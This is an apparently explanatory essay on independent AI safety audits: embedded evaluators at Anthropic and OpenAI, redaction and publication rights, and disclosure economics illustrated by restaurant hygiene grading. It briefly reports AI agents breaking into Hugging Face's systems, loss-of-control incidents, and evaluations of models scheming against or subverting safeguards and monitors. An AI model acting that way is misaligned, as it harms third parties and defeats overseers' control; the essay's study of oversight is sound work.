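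### What the companies and evaluators proposed

In September, Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", as Reuters reported in October 2026. Neither company offered auditors complete control, since Amodei kept a right to redact and OpenAI's principles let developers protect sensitive information. The auditor would decide on her conclusions, but the company could remove certain kinds of facts from the text.

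OpenAI's principles also ask both sides to agree on scope and access before testing starts. That gives the developer influence over what the auditor can publish, because she can't report findings about something she never got to examine.

Evaluators have asked for rules that would limit this influence. In September they published an open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. According to Reuters, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Otherwise a developer could weaken an assessment without editing it, for instance by sending a manager to every interview or delaying the report until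 it was out of date.

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, or covertly work against their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that an evaluator take a developer's specific safety claim, such as that no model had tried to undermine its safeguards during internal use, try to verify or disprove it, and publish the outcome. Apollo argues that an outsider can study sensitive material and tell the public only the conclusion. Readers then have to trust the evaluator, though, and a developer can avoid trouble by never making a claim it expects to fail.

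Most of these proposals concern embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. A model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. An embedded evaluator can examine these procedures. She also sees far more trade secrets than someone who tests a publicly available product, so she and the company have more to disagree about when she wants to publish.

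### The October negotiations

In mid-October, while Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating terms with evaluators, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. Its two unnamed sources said the companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take information to competitors. The sources said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

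The companies were also discussing ways to prevent leaks. One was to have their own employees observe the evaluators at work, which would make METR's private interviews hard to arrange. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. A developer has good reason to want that, but it would weaken one of Apollo's arguments for outside evaluators, that they can build up rare expertise and use it at several companies.

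Another person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model is dangerous because a new training method, which is a trade secret, makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. The company could object to publishing the method, and the evaluator could say that her report makes no sense without it, and both could be sincere.

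Both companies disputed the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it said, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

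These replies contradict less of the story than they seem to. Anthropic did not rule out that the account was right about some of its discussions, and it confirmed a right to approve newcomers. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the whole text, but a company doesn't need that power if it defines "confidential" broadly enough. A contract that Reuters saw barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, and their effect depends almost entirely on how "confidential" is defined. But the sources were describing bargaining positions, and the terms Anthropic announced for METR on 15 October were much more generous than the ones it had reportedly wanted ten days earlier.

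### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators, who then share evidence and "reasoned conclusions". Reuters describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

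| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | No name reported |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Reuters reports that every partnership except METR's is at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, but it does not place Faculty in a tier.

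Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. UA.News says these include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, while Reuters reports that METR can't see any of the three. The difference matters to readers because METR can describe the general subject of a passage it had to remove but may know little about a document it never saw. METR told Reuters that its report would describe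 the scope, access and other limits of its work (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Suppose METR found that staff had ignored warnings about a model, and Anthropic deleted a paragraph explaining what triggered the warnings. METR could still report that staff ignored the warnings and add that the deletion made the problem look less serious than it was. Readers couldn't judge who was right, but they would know about the dispute. The Illinois Act requires the developer to justify its redactions but not to publish the auditor's opinion of them.

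SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a much weaker position. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic justifies this requirement by saying that new evaluators need to learn how its models operate. A right to comment on drafts would deal with beginners' mistakes, and a right to redact would keep dangerous biology out of the published review. Approval rights also let Anthropic block a review because it dislikes the conclusion. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review, so SecureBio has a reason to be agreeable while writing it. Anthropic did let SecureBio publish a pilot review of the previous risk report.

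### Where the bank examiner comparison fails

Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, who also work on the premises, read internal documents and talk to employees over a long period. But METR will publish its findings, whereas bank examiners keep theirs secret, so Anthropic's engineers may be less frank with METR than bankers are with examiners.

Bank examiners also have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and it has to fix the serious faults they find. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and if it lost its right to publish, it would have little influence beyond persuasion.

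"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell would rather have six people than none, but he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so some things will go unreviewed. A published report could partly address this by listing what METR didn't have time to examine. Otherwise readers may assume that METR found nothing wrong with subjects the report doesn't mention.

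### OpenAI's four agreements

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models using their own methods, which it calls open-ended testing. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators deeper, "employee-like access" to internal systems. He had a particular reason to do so, because the public was learning how OpenAI's autonomous agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

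On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Assessors will see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord.

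METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers didn't intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. During this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it. A further assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had only been preliminarily agreed at the time of the announcement, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps.

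Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work than independent assessment. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but helping OpenAI's researchers improve their models isn't an audit unless it also ends in an independent conclusion about them.

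Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, and will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their own or their successors' safeguards.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

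Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three subjects, covering its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls these rights to describe the conditions of its own work "meta-transparency".

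The same principle applies to what Apollo gets to see. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because the information would make OpenAI look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The rule depends on OpenAI being honest about its motives, since Apollo can't inspect what OpenAI withholds.

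### Statements that need the company's signature

Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo finds logs that confirm this, it can publish the finding, subject to redactions. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

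There are respectable reasons for such a rule. An engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and a published error would be unfair to the company and hard to correct. OpenAI's lawyers also have reason to be careful. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued the company in November over what he called a loss of control in 80 incidents. A remark in a public assessment could end up as evidence.

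But some of the most important facts about a company leave no logs. If several engineers say that a manager pressed them to approve a model before they had finished testing it, their word may be the only evidence. OpenAI could decline to attest to their account, and the public might learn only that Apollo asked for a statement and didn't receive one. Asking may also expose the engineers. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, so it might easily guess who mentioned the manager. An engineer who expects this will probably say less, even if the published report would never name her.

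Journalists and investigators usually deal with unconfirmed statements by seeking a second source and giving the accused party a chance to reply. An audit law could require auditors to do the same. The auditor would give the developer a week or two to correct a statement, then publish what the employees had said, without names, alongside the developer's response.

### Objections to OpenAI's terms

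Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. An actual employee can talk to colleagues and read the internal Slack messages where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow access. She said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation.

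OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. These are real concessions, but OpenAI must agree to both kinds of request, and the critics were objecting to how much depends on OpenAI's agreement.

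The dispute became more bitter in October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. They said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement he wrote that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak knows first-hand how these investigations work, but he is in dispute with a former employer, and his criticism doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed him. OpenAI says the programme is a first phase and will grow. Its terms for the next phase will be better evidence of its intentions than either side's statements.

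Mowshowitz calls the four organisations good choices and is glad that OpenAI made the agreements voluntarily, but he thinks the agreements clearly fall short of employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI tied them to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. Apollo Research presents its own project as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

### What METR published under earlier terms

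METR had already tried a more cautious arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

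Letting the companies approve facts but not conclusions is sensible, and it probably persuaded them to share more. Non-public facts were still left out by default, unless the company agreed to release them. Under Anthropic's later terms for METR, the company has to ask if it wants something removed.

In an arrangement this voluntary, a company could also read its private report, dislike it and drop out. If it can leave without an announcement, the public report will cover only the companies that were content to stay, and readers won't be able to tell a company that withdrew from one that never took part. METR could prevent this by publishing a list of participants at the start, but some companies might then refuse to join.

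The investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides rare evidence of how an evaluator's relationship with a developer affects what the evaluator writes. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

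The investigators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. OpenAI didn't need to threaten them for this to happen. It was reasonable to care about the next investigation, which might matter more than any sentence in this report, but that concern can make a report milder even if the company deletes nothing.

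### What is a right to publish worth?

An auditor may hesitate to use her right to publish if the company chooses her, pays her and can replace her. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but know "that it comes at a cost".

Evaluators have tried to reduce the financial pressure. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally charges clients a market price but won't accept a fee that depends on the result. It also refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and takes staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a good verdict, but Apollo still has an incentive to please the developer in order to win another contract.

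METR is better protected against the loss of a client. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But only Anthropic can let METR study Anthropic's unreleased models, so even a well-funded evaluator could lose access by offending the developer.

The best evidence on the other side comes from METR's record. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). For example, METR objected that a survey about how staff used the model had too small a sample, and questions that weren't detailed enough, to reveal much about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. METR has also published accounts of vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI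 use to monitor their AI agents, and both companies have continued to work with it.

METR's experience with Anthropic shows that an evaluator can embarrass a developer and keep its access, but it may not apply to other evaluators. Anthropic had publicly promised independent scrutiny, and dropping a well-known nonprofit after a critical review would have made news. A developer could turn away a small, unknown evaluator much more quietly. No one outside METR can know, either, what it might have written if it had no future access to protect.

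An auditor with the right to publish also has no obligation to do so. If she is on friendly terms with a company, she can decide that her findings aren't interesting enough for a public report, and she would be exercising the independence demanded in the evaluators' letter. Supporters of auditor control rarely discuss this weakness. Under the Illinois Act, the report must be published even if neither the auditor nor the developer wants it to be.

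An auditor who wants to build a reputation, however, might exaggerate a minor fault or publish a detail without realising that attackers could use it. The developer usually knows its own systems better, and its security warnings deserve consideration even when it also has a commercial reason to give them.

### What a law could adopt

A mandate could combine the auditor's control over her conclusions with a duty to publish them by a fixed date. It could also copy the rule that bars developers from redacting a finding because it is unfavourable, and the rule that lets the auditor comment publicly on redactions. The Illinois legislature, for instance, could require developers to post the auditor's comments next to the redacted report.

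Someone has to settle disagreements about what is too dangerous to publish. In a Financial Express opinion column, a start-up investor suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. The published version would record the auditor's conclusion and any material disagreement. The FRONTIER Act already gives a similar job to the Under Secretary for its licensed assessments. Auditors, who will often be the first to notice an excessive redaction, could also bring complaints to the Act's 30-day review.

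A law could deal with the auditor's dependence on the company more directly. A supervisor could assign auditors and pay them from a fund to which every developer contributes, much as researchers arranged for pollution auditors during an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. If legislators wanted to let developers keep choosing their auditors, they could fix the auditor's term at several years and require a developer that ends it early to publish its reasons. The auditor could also publish her own account of why she left.

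The auditor should also be able to publicly correct her report after it is published. The FRONTIER Act requires her to tell only the government when a favourable finding no longer holds. If the law let her announce the change, the public wouldn't have to wait for the next regular audit to learn that the last one was wrong.

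## Whether silence gives a bad result away

A developer may gain nothing by withholding its audit if outsiders assume that the results are bad. Developers with good results would publish to avoid suspicion, and those with middling results would then have to publish too. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked perfectly, optional publication would reveal about as much as compulsory publication, and legislators could leave the choice to developers.

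### How secrecy unravels

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose auditors score every developer from 0 to 100, with the scores spread evenly over that range. Everyone knows that each developer has a score. A developer can publish its score at no cost or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. It wants outsiders to think its score is as high as possible.

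If nobody published, outsiders would assume that every developer had the average score, 50. Any developer with a score above 50 would then look better by publishing. Once those developers had published, outsiders would know that the silent ones had scores between 0 and 50, and would estimate their scores at 25. Every developer above 25 would then gain by publishing, including one with a score of 40, which had previously been better off silent. The silent group's average would fall to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain.

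In practice, outsiders who follow the reasoning will treat silence as a score of 0 from the start. Developers who expect this will publish straight away, so nobody has to go through these rounds.

### When outsiders don't know whether a result exists

Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that information can stay secret if outsiders aren't sure there is anything to disclose. A silent developer may have a bad score or may never have had an audit.

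Let p be the probability, in outsiders' eyes, that a developer has a score, and let t be the score below which developers stay silent. A share 1 − p of developers have no score, and outsiders put them at 50 on average. A further share, p × t/100, have a score below t, and these scores average t/2. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they give every silent developer the weighted average:

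(50(1 − p) + (pt/100)(t/2)) / ((1 − p) + pt/100)

A developer with a score of exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average has to equal t. If x stands for t/100, the equation simplifies to px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0. Its positive solution gives

t = 100(√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p

The table applies the formula to 100 developers.

| Probability that a score exists (p) | Scores that stay hidden | Developers with no score | Developers hiding a score |
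|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 41 | 50 | 21 |
| 0.9 | Below 24 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.99 | Below 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | None | 0 | 0 |

When p, the chance that a developer has a score, is 0.5, a developer that scored 5 can stay silent and outsiders will treat it as if it had scored 41. Raising p to 0.9 makes silence look worse, but it doesn't reduce the number of developers hiding a score, because many more of them have one. Even a 1% chance that a developer has no score lets those with the worst results look better by staying silent.

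A compulsory audit can raise p to 1 only if outsiders know which companies the law covers and when each auditor has finished. New York City's employers could avoid suspicion about their hiring software because outsiders couldn't tell which of them needed an audit. If a signatory of the non-binding White House accord says nothing, outsiders can't be sure that it has had an audit. Illinois sets no deadline for finishing an audit, which would also give developers an excuse for silence if the Act didn't require publication.

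Legislators could keep publication optional and still largely solve this problem by making developers announce the date they received the auditor's report. The announcement would reveal no trade secrets and wouldn't help an attacker.

### When publication has a cost

Robert Verrecchia described another obstacle in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose everyone knows that each developer has a score, but publishing it harms a developer as much as a 10-point drop in outsiders' estimate of its score. A developer with a score of t then gets the equivalent of t − 10 if it publishes. If it and every developer below it stay silent, outsiders estimate its score at t/2, midway between 0 and t. The two values are equal when t is 20, so developers with scores below 20 stay silent.

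The rounds of reasoning now stop short of full publication. If outsiders assume that silent developers score 50 on average, only developers scoring above 60 find publication worthwhile. The silent group's average then falls to 30, so those above 40 publish. Further rounds lower the cut-off to 30, 25 and 22.5, and it approaches 20 without reaching it. In general, the final cut-off is twice the cost of publication, so nobody publishes if that cost is 50 points or more.

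In this case, outsiders still know from a developer's silence that it scored less than 20, and they treat its score as 10. But they can't tell a 2 from an 18, which could be the difference between a developer with a dangerous safeguard and one with none.

Outsiders learn less from silence if the cost of publication varies between developers. Suppose publication costs half the developers 10 points and the other half, which have more valuable trade secrets, 40 points. If outsiders estimate a silent developer's score at s, the low-cost developers hide scores below s + 10 and the others hide scores below s + 40. The average of all the hidden scores must equal s, so s is √850, or about 29. Low-cost developers can therefore hide any score below 39, instead of below 20, because outsiders may think they have valuable trade secrets.

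Making the audit compulsory does not reduce the harm that publishing it can do to an AI developer. Publication may reveal trade secrets, help attackers or give lawyers evidence to use against the developer. A bad result is likely to do more harm, because a report that lists many weaknesses is more useful to attackers and lawyers. Redacting the report or publishing only a short summary reduces the harm. A compulsory audit therefore removes the obstacle that Dye described, provided that outsiders know the audit has taken place, but it does not remove the one that Verrecchia described.

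### When a duty to publish discourages testing

A duty to publish can even leave outsiders with less information if testing is voluntary. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, 1985) shows this for a seller who can choose whether to test a product.

Suppose a developer has never been audited and doesn't know what it would score. If the law requires any developer that commissions an audit to publish it, silence proves that a developer hasn't had one, and outsiders estimate its score at 50. An audit is as likely to produce a score below 50 as above it, so the developer can't expect to gain from one. Because it would also have to pay the auditor and risk a terrible result, a cautious developer would choose not to be audited.

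If publication is optional, the same developer can publish a good score and hide a bad one. While outsiders still assume that a silent developer would score 50, it would publish half the time, with an average score of 75, and be rated 50 the rest of the time, for an overall average of 62.5. Every developer has the same incentive to get audited, so outsiders start to expect that everyone has been. They then become suspicious of silence, because a developer can't easily prove that it never commissioned an audit. If audits are cheap enough, every developer gets one, and developers publish progressively lower scores until only the worst results stay hidden.

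Compulsory audits change this because developers can no longer choose to stay ignorant. They must have the audit even if they also have to publish it. But a duty to publish every audit could discourage them from having voluntary ones, such as the trial audits that Levi and colleagues recommend to developers preparing for Illinois's requirement. Developers that skipped a trial audit would find their weaknesses later.

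### Do people assume the worst?

All of this assumes that people draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested that assumption in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or said nothing. Senders couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. If the theory were right, senders would reveal every number except perhaps a 1, and receivers would treat silence as a 1.

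Senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, but they hid more than the theory predicts. Senders expected receivers to guess too high when shown no number, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback on what silent senders had hidden.

That is discouraging for AI audits, because outsiders will rarely get such feedback. They would need to learn repeatedly what withheld audits contained, perhaps through leaks, lawsuits or accidents. The players were also guessing a number in a simple game, whereas someone judging a developer has to guess what is in a long technical report. But investors and journalists have more time and more at stake than players in a laboratory, so they may be more suspicious.

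### Restaurants in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and within a month the county had approved hygiene grade cards. From January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card at its next inspection, with an A for a score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Cities within the county could decide whether to require restaurants to display their cards, and those that did so introduced the requirement at different times. Until a city required display, its restaurants could choose not to show their cards.

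Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), used these differences to compare voluntary with compulsory display at 13,544 restaurants. Hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points where display was compulsory and by 3.25 points, about three-quarters as much, where it was voluntary. Jin and Leslie warn against treating this as good evidence for unraveling, because restaurants in the voluntary areas may have been preparing for compulsory display. By the end of 1998, 80% of the restaurants were in cities that had made display compulsory.

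The revenue results suggest that customers didn't assume the worst. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by about 1% at C restaurants. Under voluntary display, A restaurants gained 3.3%, but B and C restaurants did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers who saw no card wrongly concluded that the inspector hadn't come yet. If so, restaurants with poor grades benefited from the uncertainty that Dye described, although every restaurant was subject to inspection.

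The study's most famous finding, which officials and commentators cited in many later debates over restaurant grading, was that compulsory display reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the longer record didn't support this finding. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994, and admissions were already falling when Los Angeles introduced the cards. When the researchers applied the original method to neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their restaurant grading, they found the same apparent effect.

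In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) found that admissions in Los Angeles still fell compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have had benefits beyond the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and that the outbreak appeared to come mainly from a single large egg ranch. The salmonella explanation is much more convincing, because if the cards had been responsible, admissions should have fallen first in Los Angeles and later elsewhere, but they fell everywhere at once.

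The reanalysis didn't re-examine the scores or the revenue, the results relevant to silence. But it does make the rise in scores harder to interpret, because Jin and Leslie had relied heavily on the hospital data to show that kitchens had also become cleaner. An unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90 after the cards arrived, probably because inspectors were overlooking small violations to give them an A.

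### Silence from good restaurants

Outsiders can see more clearly who stays silent in Maricopa County, Arizona, because they can work out the grades that restaurants withhold. Since October 2011, county inspectors have asked restaurant managers before each routine inspection whether they want a letter grade. If the manager says no, the county's website shows "not participating" instead of the grade, but still lists every violation and the rules for turning violations into a grade.

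*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examined about 65,000 inspections under this system. Managers accepted a grade in only 58% of them. Of the restaurants that declined, 49% would have received an A, so a customer who assumed the worst would usually have been badly wrong. Among restaurants that qualified for an A, those with the cleanest records were less likely to accept the grade than those that barely qualified.

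The study attributes this to countersignaling, in which the best performers stay silent because disclosing a good result would make them look merely good. A famous restaurant, for example, doesn't need a card in the window. A frontier developer with a strong reputation for safety could likewise choose not to publish its audit, which would make it easier for a less careful competitor to stay silent too.

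Maricopa isn't an exact test of the theory, though. Managers had to choose before they knew the result, whereas a developer that decides after reading its audit can hide only bad results. Declining was also the default, so some managers may have declined because they didn't want to decide on the spot.

### Hygiene ratings in England and Wales

British inspectors rate food businesses from 0 (urgent improvement necessary) to 5. Wales has required businesses to display their ratings since 2013, while England lets them choose. In late 2025, mystery shoppers working for the Food Standards Agency found rating stickers at 95% of the Welsh businesses they visited and 70% of the English ones. The English figure had risen from 55% in 2017 to 72% in 2024 without a change in the law, so voluntary display can spread, but slowly.

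The shoppers also visited 413 English businesses with ratings of 0, 1 or 2. Only 71 displayed a sticker, and only one of those stickers was valid. Most of the others appeared to come from an earlier inspection. Under voluntary display, customers therefore learned almost nothing about the worst businesses' current ratings, except what they could infer from a missing sticker.

Customers could infer little from a missing sticker. Only about 3% of English food businesses have such low ratings. If 82% of those businesses and 30% of all businesses display nothing, roughly one in twelve businesses without a sticker has a low rating. That is nearly three times the overall rate, but most businesses without a sticker still have better ratings. Some businesses told the Food Standards Agency that they had nowhere suitable to put the sticker or had never received one. Customers can also look up ratings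 online instead of guessing.

Wales and England may differ in other ways, so the comparison between them isn't an experiment. But the invalid stickers show that companies can avoid suspicion by displaying an invalid sticker instead of none. A developer could do the same by leaving last year's favourable audit on its website after receiving a worse one. Outsiders would be harder to fool if every published audit stated when the auditor finished and which models she examined, and the developer had to announce when it received a new report.

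### Who would react to a developer's silence?

Even if outsiders interpret silence correctly, a developer has little reason to publish unless their suspicion harms it. Investors could refuse to buy its shares or lend to it. But an investor about to commit a large sum can ask to read the audit under a confidentiality agreement, and a developer that has satisfied its investors privately gains less from publishing. Investors also can't lose more than they put in, so they might accept a small risk of a catastrophe that would harm strangers far more.

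Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to be suspicious of a developer that withholds its audit. They could charge it more or refuse to cover it. But an insurer is concerned only with the losses its policy covers, up to the policy's limit. If the policy excludes catastrophes, the insurer has little reason to care about the part of the audit that matters most to the public.

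A large customer can also ask for a private copy of the audit, as companies do with SOC 2 reports. A hospital will want to know whether a developer's model could leak patient records. It has less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because using a different model wouldn't protect the hospital from them. The hospital also can't penalize a developer for withholding its audit by switching to one that publishes if none of the few suppliers does.

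Legislators have the clearest reason to act on behalf of people who aren't investors or customers. They can hold hearings, demand documents and, if developers stay silent, make publication compulsory. That threat may do more than suspicion alone to get developers to publish. According to Bederson and colleagues, disclosure in many markets has stayed incomplete until a government required it or threatened to. The euro-area banks that agreed to publish their capital requirements knew a law was coming, but American developers can't be sure Congress will pass one.

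### Are the results comparable?

Silence is informative only if people agree on what a good result looks like. The Los Angeles restaurant grade cards made agreement easy. Inspectors took off five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches, so an A meant roughly the same thing at every restaurant.

Auditors of AI developers have no such scale. Suppose one developer has a strict framework and breaks three of its 40 promises, while a competitor has a vague framework and keeps all ten. If only the competitor publishes its audit, outsiders who assume the worst will conclude that the stricter developer is less safe, when the opposite may be true. The stricter developer could publish and explain, but it might reasonably expect headlines about the three broken promises.

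Audits are easier to compare when they all answer the same question. Illinois auditors must each say whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the same section of the same Act. Suppose a law required that verdict but let developers choose whether to publish it. A developer that had passed would lose almost nothing by publishing one sentence, so outsiders could fairly assume that a silent developer had failed. They still wouldn't know how badly it had failed, or whether its framework was any good. A risk assessment is much harder to reduce to a sentence, and a developer that withheld a worrying one could plausibly say that the assessor's methods were poor.

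There are so few frontier developers that if five published comparable results and one didn't, journalists would notice immediately and ask why. But if all of them kept quiet, outsiders would have nothing to compare, and the companies might prefer to leave it that way. The signatories of the White House accord could easily find out at their regular meetings whether the others meant to publish.

Annual audits also give a developer a reason not to start publishing. If it published a good report in 2027 and nothing in 2028, outsiders would probably guess that the 2028 report was worse. Bederson and colleagues discuss a similar theory by the economist Michael Grubb, in which even the best companies stay silent because disclosing once creates an expectation that they will do it again. They found no evidence of this among Maricopa's restaurants, but a restaurant gets a new inspection within months,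 while a developer might remain under suspicion for a year.

A contract or law could make each developer decide in advance whether to publish its next several audits, much as some governments agree in advance to publish the anti-torture committee's reports. A developer that refused would attract some suspicion, but one that agreed couldn't publish only in good years.

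## Whether publicity makes audits more truthful and conduct safer

People can behave differently before and during an audit if they expect it to be published. A developer may take more care with its models if the public will read the results. Its employees may tell the auditor less, because they could lose their jobs if a newspaper reported their remarks. The auditor may check her work more thoroughly if other specialists will read it, though she may also write more vaguely if she expects lawyers to read it.

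Publicity can improve a developer's conduct while making its audits less truthful. If it makes a developer repair its monitoring but also stops engineers from telling auditors what is still broken, the published reports will improve faster than the company does. To find out whether publicity works, researchers therefore have to measure conduct separately from what the auditor reports.

### Truthful audits without publication

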